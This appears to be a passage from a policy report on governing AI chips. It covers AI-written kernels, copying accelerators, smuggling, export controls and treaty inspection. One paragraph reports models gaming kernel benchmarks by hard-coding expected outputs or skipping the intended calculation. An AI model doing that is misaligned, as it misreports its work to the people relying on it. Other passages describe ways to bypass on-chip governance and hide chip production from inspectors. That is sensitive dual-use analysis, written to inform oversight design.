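| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Anonymous A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Anonymous B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

The better system was nearly as reliable on most of the other chips as on Nvidia's. It needed 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens, but the added cost is small. The whole study used 15 billion tokens, which cost about $20,000. At that average rate, the 173 million tokens for the chip that needed the most would cost about $230, and even ten times that would be small compared with an engineer's salary.

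On Nvidia's A100, Claude Code correctly reproduced 94% of the common operations in cuBLAS but only 68% of vLLM's specialised ones. Its cuBLAS versions ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's. Tuned libraries are therefore still valuable, although Triton itself may account for some of the speed gap.

Ascend is harder because models have seen little Ascend C code in training. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCANN*, found that without extra documentation, models couldn't write a kernel that compiled for any but the simplest operations. With documentation and repeated attempts, they succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on four of six test operations and 56% on a fifth. They never succeeded on the sixth, which just adds a set of numbers across a larger array. *AscendCraft* (2026) improved success rates by having the model write in a simpler language first and then translating the result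 in stages. The Shenzhen team also used an AI agent to tune some kernels in its training run.

Benchmarks can overstate these abilities. *LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that models sometimes hard-code the expected outputs or skip the intended calculation, and Zang and colleagues caught dozens of similar shortcuts. A kernel that passes every test may also fail when it runs alongside others, which is how many of Yu's bugs appeared. But models newer than Opus 4.6 would probably score higher, and each open-source Ascend library gives them more examples to learn from.

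AI would also help a foundry copying chips to maintain a fork of CUDA or retune kernels for a smaller chip, but it helps the makers of other chips more, because they have more code to write. The advantage of copying is therefore shrinking. It is already small for the few models a state would care about most, since a large laboratory can tune each of them by hand. It is larger for universities and small companies, which run many unusual programs that nobody has tuned for Ascend.

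## Does a state that could copy the chip need to?

A state that could manufacture a copy of a governed accelerator could also manufacture chips of its own, which would have no governance logic to remove. The case against bothering with copies has four premises:

1. Ungoverned copies need a foundry outside the control of the governing parties, the governments that require the governance mechanism.
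2. Wafers, yield, memory and packaging limit that foundry's output, whatever design it makes.
3. On that foundry's process, a copied design gives little more computing per wafer than a chip designed for the process.
4. Copying saves little time or engineering.

If all four are true, copying adds little to a state's own chip programme. That would do little to reassure the governing parties, because the chips from that programme would be ungoverned too.

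### Who controls the foundry

A foundry such as TSMC would not knowingly make a governed accelerator without the governance logic if the foundry's government forbade it. But TSMC unknowingly made millions of dies for Huawei through Sophgo, so a determined customer can get past a foundry's checks.

A copy would be harder to disguise than Huawei's own design was. TSMC has the H100's layout on file, and software could search a new customer's layout for the same circuits. The United States has also tightened its chip-making rules. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that advanced logic chips from designers without US approval are restricted data-centre chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

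Perhaps no foundry is fully outside the governing parties' control. In 2024 SemiAnalysis estimated that American companies supplied more than half of the foreign equipment going into Huawei's fab network and its partners. Withholding tools and servicing would therefore reduce a Chinese foundry's output, but it would affect copies and indigenous chips alike, so it gives the state no reason to prefer copies.

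### Whether the design affects output

The second premise is not quite right, because designs differ in how much of each scarce input they use. Memory is currently the scarcest input, and an H100 copy would provide almost twice as much FP8 computing per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's Ascend 950DT does.

But Huawei can design chips that need less HBM, and its 950PR apparently uses none. The 950PRs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 equal about 380,000 H100s. By the estimate under "Supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging", Chinese HBM could be enough for 290,000 H100 copies that year, which would match only about 220,000 originals.

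Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Without more memory, though, most of those dies would have to go into chips like the 950PR or be stored, and so would most copied dies.

### Computing per wafer

One objection to the third premise is that Nvidia's architecture is better than Huawei's. On the same SMIC process, a ported H100 would do about 40% more FP8 arithmetic per square millimetre than Huawei's 950DT. But the ported H100 would also have a larger die, so defects would ruin a greater share of the chips and reduce that advantage.

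The table compares three designs on SMIC's N+3 process. The die sizes and speeds of the H100 ports come from "Re-implementing a leading-edge chip on an older process". The defect rate (0.26 per cm²) and packaging yield (80%) come from "Yield and wafer capacity at a foundry without EUV". The table assumes that spare circuits can cover half of each die and ignores the area needed to link two dies.

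| Design | Dies printed per wafer | Usable dies | Finished chips per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-down H100, one 858 mm² die | 60 | 33% | 16 | 12 |
| Full H100 split into two 500 mm² dies | 111 | 52% | 23 | 20 |
| Ascend 950DT, two 400 mm² dies | 143 | 59% | 34 | 17 |

The simplest port would give about 30% less computing power per wafer than Huawei's chip, despite its better architecture. The split version would give about 15% more than Huawei's chip, or about 30% more if SMIC's yield were perfect.

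These are peak speeds. In the comparison under "Software compatibility as the reason to copy", Ascend clusters appeared to lose perhaps a quarter of their speed to immature software and slower networks. If a copy avoided all of that loss, the split H100 would lead by about 50%. This is probably the best case for copying the H100, and it depends on Huawei's software not improving before the first copies arrive around 2030.

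A newer architecture might have a larger advantage. Nvidia's Rubin is more than four times as fast as the 950DT in FP4, even after adjusting for Rubin's larger dies and denser process. But much of that lead comes from devoting more of the chip to FP4, which Huawei already plans to do and can do without copying Nvidia's circuits.

So the third premise is roughly true for the H100, but could fail for a future chip whose advantage was harder to imitate.

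### Time and engineering

Porting the chip from complete RTL is estimated to take 41 months and cost $480 million, and porting it from a recovered netlist about five years and $660 million (see "The cost of masks, tape-outs, respins and validation"). Huawei and Cambricon each replaced a TSMC-made accelerator with a new design on SMIC's process in about three years. Even if designing a new chip took a year longer than porting one, employing the same 600 engineers for that year would add only $120 million.

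The comparison is rough, because both firms had designed accelerators before. But porting a design skips only the early stages, and the later ones (layout, timing, masks and validation) take most of the time. The state could avoid having to remove governance logic by copying an older chip that has none, such as the H100, but the copy would then be even further behind.

Borrowing parts of a design may be a better use of stolen files than copying the whole chip. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic happens in one block that repeats more than a hundred times. Engineers with the RTL for that block could port it alone and design the memory system around whatever HBM they could get. Test benches and records of rejected designs could also save them months of experiments.

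This is a good objection to the fourth premise if "copying" includes borrowing. It doesn't show that a state would need a complete copy, because the result would be an indigenous chip with some stolen parts. Its makers would leave out a separate guarantee processor from the start. If the original designers had scattered security blocks through the chip, as Petrie proposes, the borrowers would have to remove only the security blocks in the part they took. Protecting design files is still worthwhile, but mainly because stolen files could speed up the development of indigenous chips.

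A first-time entrant would not have Huawei's designers, so a proven design with existing software could save it years of deciding what to build. But porting the design would require many of the skills the state lacked, such as timing closure and analogue design. A team that couldn't design an accelerator would probably also struggle to remove circuits from someone else's.

There may be few states that can make advanced chips but can't get them designed. Designers are much easier to find than advanced fabs, and Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China and the other places with such fabs also have companies that design AI chips. A newcomer could hire engineers abroad or pay a design-services firm, much as OpenAI worked with Broadcom. Copying would help most if a state somehow acquired a good fab before it had a chip industry.

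### A state that hosts or seizes a leading-edge fab

The argument is much weaker for a state that controls the fab where the governed chip is made. That state would have the layout, masks, test programs and the right process, so it could make an exact copy immediately, without porting the design to another process.

The state could also make a modified design cheaply. If a few signals carried the result of the licence check, engineers might bypass it by changing only the wiring. Under the earlier budget, this metal-only respin and final validation would take about six months and cost $35 million. Bypassing thousands of security blocks that also do essential work would require more extensive changes.

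A wafer of genuine H100 dies would also provide roughly twice as much computing power as SMIC could get from a wafer of either the split H100 or the 950DT. It would give about 38 finished chips at TSMC's 2023 defect rate, with the same assumptions about spare circuits and packaging.

A state that hosts the fab peacefully would have the engineers and suppliers it needed, but an invader might not. A leading-edge fab depends on imported chemicals, spare parts and technical support. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan.

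Memory would be a problem even if the machines survived. A line processing 20,000 wafers a month could make about 9 million H100s a year, which would need about 730 million gigabytes of HBM. That is more than eight times the HBM in all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects in 2026. South Korea is better placed than an occupier of Taiwan would be, because it has both Samsung's foundry and the two largest HBM makers.

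### Secret overproduction from genuine masks

A foundry could make extra chips without changing the design. Suppose it records one good die on each wafer as defective. The reported yield would fall by less than two percentage points, but a foundry running 20,000 wafers a month would gain 240,000 dies a year. After packaging losses, that would leave about 190,000 accelerators, nearly enough for two clusters of 100,000.

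Undeclared chips would still contain the governance logic. They would be missing from a registry of declared chips, and they might avoid licensing if the foundry could write its own keys into the fuses. If the layout instead contained the licensing authority's key, the chips would stop working when their usage allowance ran out. The designer could also write the keys at its own facility after the wafers left the foundry, or use logic locking so that undeclared chips never worked.

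Overproduction would suit a state that wanted to hide a moderate number of accelerators. The state would still have to find HBM and packaging for them without attracting attention.

### A foundry that catches up

If SMIC matched TSMC's 5nm-class density, H100 ports would improve, but so would Huawei's own chips. It would matter more if SMIC matched TSMC's design rules closely enough to use a stolen layout directly, because that could remove most of the 18 months allowed for porting and make the fourth premise false.

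Such a foundry would probably belong to a state with experienced chip designers, since it would take years to develop and would need customers in the meantime. By then the governing parties would also have lost their main advantage, being the only ones able to make competitive chips.

### A treaty that covers indigenous chips

The four premises compare an ungoverned copy with an ungoverned indigenous chip, but an international agreement could require governance mechanisms in indigenous chips too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. The agreement would start with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add random audits and, later, on-chip mechanisms.

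Barnett and Scher go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Their open research questions include how controls on specialised chips could sustain a long moratorium and how long a state would need to produce AI chips domestically.

Under a treaty like this, copying would be the cheapest way to cheat. A state would already have the RTL, test benches, masks and a suitable manufacturing process for its own governed accelerator. It could change the wiring or prepare a second version without the governance logic, at little cost and with no loss of speed. If the chip were similar to the 950DT, five per cent of a line processing 20,000 wafers a month would produce the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s a year.

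The first two premises still apply, because the state needs a foundry and enough memory. The third and fourth no longer matter. An openly sold indigenous chip is not an alternative when it has to be governed too.

Belfield's agreement relies on the threat of losing imports. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. The threat is strongest against states that can't make their own accelerators. It would also matter to China, which still gets much of its computing power from foreign chips.

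### Licensed sales

The United States barred exports to China of the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. In late 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the government began to review export applications individually. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on the way to China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company is understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

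Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Hopper family includes the H100 and H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason.

Beijing has been the tighter constraint on H200 imports. About 600,000 of the chips are in storage in Hong Kong because China won't approve large-scale imports, according to Reuters' sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, while the $2.4 billion in sales would cover only 80,000. The difference may be because Nvidia sold some of the chips in earlier quarters or still owns many of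 them.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under the licences. If the 600,000 in Hong Kong entered too, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China's refusal of these chips suggests that it values independence from American suppliers enough to accept a severe shortage. It would presumably be even less willing to rely on chips with an American off-switch.

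Chinese firms can still buy weaker chips legally. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

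BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced in November that it was bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

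The limit applies across linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Data centres that already exceeded it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

It seems to be having an effect already. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The paper adds that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

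Renting is a poor way to escape hardware governance, because the chips remain in a country that can inspect them and their owner can cut off the customer without needing a special circuit in the chip.

### Smuggling

Smuggling has supplied far more computing power than licensed H200 sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2025.

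Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips and combined them. The first started with court cases and press reports about diverted chips, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. But the first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that gets detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

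Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the H100 equivalent could be higher. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nvidia disagrees and calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

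Trade records support the higher estimates. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. These records also include ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must contain AI chips, because those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average.

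Individual cases are harder to prove. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other restricted chips to purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

By the end of October, a server with eight smuggled H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $110,000 per chip) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. An Ascend 950DT costs about $37,000 and has half the H200's FP8 speed, so a smuggled H200 now costs about 50% more for the same peak computing power. Buyers who pay this presumably value Nvidia's software and the H200's faster memory.

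### The routes compared

The table uses China's position in 2026 unless it says otherwise. "Detectability" means how easily the governing parties could notice the route in use.

| Route | Time | Cost | Yearly output | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Not feasible at SMIC; immediate for a state that controls the original fab | Wafers, memory and packaging | None at SMIC; about 38 H100s per wafer at the original fab | Low if hidden within normal production |
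| Port without governance logic | 3½ to 5 years | $480–660 million to develop, plus manufacturing | About 220,000 H100-equivalents from the 2026 supply of Chinese HBM | Medium; the fab is visible but the design may not be |
| Indigenous chip | Available now; about 3 years for a new design | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars per design, plus manufacturing | 880,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | High if sold openly |
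| Licensed H200s | Shipments stopped in November | Assumed $30,000 per chip, plus tariff | About 40,000 chips reached the mainland (Grunewald) | High; exporters need licences |
| Rented chips | Quick until November; now needs licences above the threshold | Rental fees | No reliable total; Megaspeed alone had up to 136,000 chips | High if data centres identify their customers |
| Smuggled chips | Weeks or months | About $110,000 per H200 | About 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 (Epoch AI) | Partial; perhaps a quarter gets detected |

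The figure for indigenous chips may be too high. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figure also includes chips that use stockpiled Korean memory, which Huawei can't replace.

Even at the lower figure, indigenous chips have the advantage of being available now, and a port would eventually compete with them for the same memory. Smuggled chips use none of China's wafers or HBM, so they add to indigenous production instead of displacing it.

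Smuggling would lose much of its value once exported chips had strong governance mechanisms, because the smuggled chips would have them too. But developing those mechanisms and getting enough governed chips into use could take five and a half to eight years. Until then, a state that wanted ungoverned Nvidia chips could stockpile originals, which are faster than any copy SMIC could make.

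## Detecting ungoverned chip production and deterring it

Exporters, customs officers and data centres hold records of smuggled and licensed chips. If a state makes its own ungoverned accelerators, most of the records stay inside its borders. Other governments would have to infer its output from what they could see outside the fab, or persuade it to let inspectors in.

### What outsiders can see

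Fabs are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it highly feasible to spot fab construction by satellite. Electricity use can also reveal whether a fab is running. But neither satellite images nor electricity use shows whether the fab is making phone processors or AI accelerators.

The number of immersion scanners that ASML has sold to China gives only a rough ceiling on output, because outsiders don't know how often the scanners break down, how many exposures each wafer needs, or how many scanners work on older processes. This is one reason estimates of China's advanced capacity range from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

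Ansari lists photomasks among the inputs that governments could control. A chip designer that ordered masks abroad would leave a record, but SMIC has its own mask shop. Outsiders would probably learn of a new mask set there only from an informant or an inspector.

HBM purchases are a better sign, because few companies make HBM and accelerators use most of it. A state that bought much more than its declared accelerators needed would have to account for the excess. Tracking HBM wouldn't catch chips like Huawei's 950PR, which apparently uses a type of memory common in phones.

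A large cluster of finished accelerators would also stand out because of the power it needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. They note, however, that a state might power a cluster covertly with reactors like those on aircraft carriers.

A teardown provides the most conclusive evidence, and is how TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators. But somebody has to get hold of a chip first, and a state could keep every copy in its own data centres.

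### Telling a copy from an indigenous chip

A copied chip and an indigenous one look the same from outside the fab, since both need wafers, masks, memory and power. To tell them apart, analysts would need the mask data, a chip, or access to a computer containing one.

Analysts could recognise an exact copy from photographs of the die. A port would have a new layout, so they would have to look for signs of shared logic, such as the undocumented behaviour that linked the East German U880 to the Z80. Testing the chip with software might be quicker. If it ran Nvidia's compiled libraries unchanged, it would be either a copy or a very closely compatible chip. Analysts could also try running it without a licence to find out whether its maker had disabled an off-switch.

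The distinction would matter to Nvidia and to investigators trying to find out who had leaked the design, but much less under a regime that limits total computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s, whoever designed the chips. Nine of Huawei's 144-gigabyte Ascend 950DTs would exceed the memory limit, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s.

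If a treaty let governed chips run with less supervision, inspectors would need to know whether a chip's governance logic was present and working, but they still wouldn't need to know who had designed the rest of the chip.

### Inspecting production under a treaty

Scher and Thiergart rate methods of monitoring chip production by their feasibility and by how long governments would need to design and implement them.

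| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras inside fabs | High | Less than a year |
| Satellites watching for new fabs | High | Less than a year |
| Intelligence on unregistered production | High | Less than a year |
| Keeping track of people who can design or make advanced chips | High | Less than a year |
| Tracking materials and equipment, such as EUV machines | Medium | 1–3 years |

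"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The ratings don't measure how likely a method is to catch a cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

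They also propose that inspectors evaluate chip designs and check a few randomly chosen chips against them. This is the most direct defence against a state that registers a design with governance mechanisms but manufactures a modified one.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of the fabrication of processors and HBM, then of testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap the world's annual production so that no country built enough capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval.

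The draft borrows from arms control. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Watching the gates would work less well at a fab, because a standard carrier box fits in a car and holds 25 wafers, enough for about 850 Ascend 950DTs at the yields assumed earlier. Inspectors would therefore need to count wafers inside the fab.

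Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose registering fabs and some types of manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would make random visits to check that each machine was on its registered production line and that no line was making unregistered AI chips. In the plants that made guarantee processors, the equipment might be locked so that it could not print any other design without an international representative's approval. Such a lock would be much harder to arrange at SMIC, which makes chips for many customers.

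They also suggest testing about one in every thousand finished flexHEG devices and imaging some of these in detail. If inspectors test a share *p* of the devices, and *n* of them are compromised, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance when there are 3,000. But this only works for devices that the manufacturer declares. If a state sent its modified chips straight to a secret data centre, inspectors could not sample them.

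### Hiding production in an open supply chain

Scher and Thiergart write that "covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult", and Scher and colleagues similarly call the existing chain hard to replicate in secret. This is convincing for a state starting from nothing, which would need a fab, hundreds of imported machines, specialised chemicals and experienced engineers. A foreign intelligence agency would have many chances to notice.

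China already has SMIC for processors, CXMT for memory and several packaging firms, all operating openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this emerging supply chain but still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible. They suggest tracking EUV machines, but this would miss all of SMIC's production because SMIC has no EUV machines.

China has no reason to hide its accelerators unless there is a treaty. It would then need to conceal only those its fabs made beyond the number it declared, and the difficulty would depend on how many there were.

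If a state foundry secretly used 5% of a line processing 20,000 wafers a month to make Ascend 950DTs, it would get about 400,000 chips a year. Inspectors who could test wafers from anywhere in the fab would need to test only 59 random ones for a 95% chance of finding an undeclared one. The chips would also need about 59 million gigabytes of HBM, at 144 gigabytes each. That is more than two and a half times all the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects in Ascend chips in 2026, so somebody would probably notice.

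A much smaller diversion could still break a strict treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could reach that limit in about a month. To match them with 950DTs, a state would need about 60 wafers, or three carrier boxes, and a little over 1% of the same HBM supply.

Sixty wafers are 0.025% of the line's yearly output. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one by random sampling, inspectors would have to test about 12,000 wafers a year. They might do better by comparing the fab's computer records with its use of wafers and chemicals, or by offering rewards to whistleblowers. They might not detect the cluster either. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 AI chips are probably easy to find, but are unsure about those with 1,000.

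A covert chip supply chain is very hard to build, but hiding a little of the output from an open one may be fairly easy. If inspectors could enter the fabs, a treaty would have a good chance of stopping China from secretly gaining hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Preventing a single medium-sized training run would depend much more on informants and on monitoring data centres.

### What would deter a state

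Aarne and Petrie assume that if governments can detect violations, they can deter them through retaliation. They concede that no mechanism would stop a country with independent chip production from deciding to make chips without flexHEG. Member states would have to keep renegotiating which chips needed it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, let members disrupt dangerous AI projects.

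Cutting off chip imports, the threat behind Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would have less effect on China than on most countries. Beijing is already refusing to let in about 600,000 H200s. It might worry more about losing lithography equipment, spare parts and servicing, which it can't yet replace.

China might also comply to keep the United States in the agreement. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would give both countries a veto and the right to verify each other's compliance. If either country openly resumed building ungoverned chips, the other could do the same, and America's allies can make far more of them than China can. This would deter China only as long as it valued American restraint more than its own freedom to build ungoverned chips.

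### How long manufacturing stays concentrated

Ansari argues that governments can require hardware mechanisms only while a few friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. In the pessimistic scenario, this period ends around 2032, as Chinese fabs improve and developers learn to train models across many small sites. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036.

If chip firms began work now, governed chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034, based on the earlier estimate of five and a half to eight years. That would be too late in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and just in time in the optimistic one. But the dates in these scenarios are rough, and an error of a few years in either direction would change this conclusion.

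Washington's ability to put conditions on chips also ends at different times for different countries. Washington can put conditions on the chips that Malaysia or Brazil buys until Huawei has enough accelerators to export, but it already can't do so for the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. Governing those chips requires China's agreement, even if the rest of the industry remains concentrated.

### Do strict controls speed up Chinese production?

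Some critics think that controls hasten the end of that concentration. Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues (2026) in which very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lenient ones let circumvention continue. In the model, the most effective controls lie between these extremes and keep compliance costs manageable for companies. The model explains how controls could backfire, but by itself it can't show whether today's controls are already too strict.

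CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that export controls have limited China's access to equipment for next-generation chips. It also reports that the controls have led China to invest more in its own industry and have reduced American firms' market share, leaving those firms less revenue to spend on research.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers learn to do more with limited computing power. That could help DeepSeek train better models, but it doesn't help SMIC make more chips. On the other side, the paper cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation.

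*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) raises a broader objection, that controls have had little long-run success in stopping technology from spreading. It also finds little evidence that a performance gap would last. So far the gap between Huawei's accelerators and Nvidia's has grown, but China's progress in memory is more consistent with the argument. The paper noted that Chinese firms planned to ship HBM3 by 2026, and CXMT has since sent customers samples of the newer HBM3E, though with poor yields.

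It is hard to know what China would have done without the controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States blacklisted Huawei, so it already wanted its own chip industry. But sanctions are the obvious explanation for at least part of the surge in Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment between 2022 and 2024.

The backlash argument is stronger against chip controls than against equipment controls. A ban on selling accelerators gives Chinese chip designers more customers, which probably speeds them up. A ban on selling lithography machines also makes Chinese firms want substitutes, but it takes away the tools they would use to expand in the meantime. Even so, relaxing chip controls may not slow China down now, since Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington agreed to sell.

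According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the dispute depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how good China's chip industry is by then. Someone who expects such AI within a few years might accept faster Chinese self-sufficiency in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, while someone who expects it in 2045 would worry more about strengthening a future competitor. In *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, Triolo supports keeping export controls but wants clearer definitions and thresholds that change with the technology.

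### Nvidia's objection

Another worry is that buyers will avoid chips with governance mechanisms because they don't trust them. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company said that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that both were a bad idea. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia also fears that tracking would make foreign customers trust it less and reduce its market share. Industry groups called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "burdensome". If customers switched to Huawei, more of the world's AI chips would come from factories where the US government couldn't require any governance mechanisms.

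Supporters reply that this confuses location checks with off-switches. A location check based on signal delay needs no off-switch and doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or expose the customer's data. James Petrie notes that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could make, so customers would lose a lot by leaving.

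Events since then mostly favour the supporters, at least on location checks. Nvidia now plans to require location-checking software at many foreign cloud companies, so it evidently thinks those customers will accept it. Huawei has shelved its global launch because it can't meet demand at home, so buyers outside China have few Chinese accelerators to switch to.

Nvidia's objection is stronger against off-switches. A foreign government might tolerate an American company knowing roughly where its chips are, but letting Washington turn them off would be a much bigger risk. Sharing control of the licences among several governments, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would reduce that risk. Without shared control, some buyers might choose a slower Huawei chip once Huawei had enough to sell.
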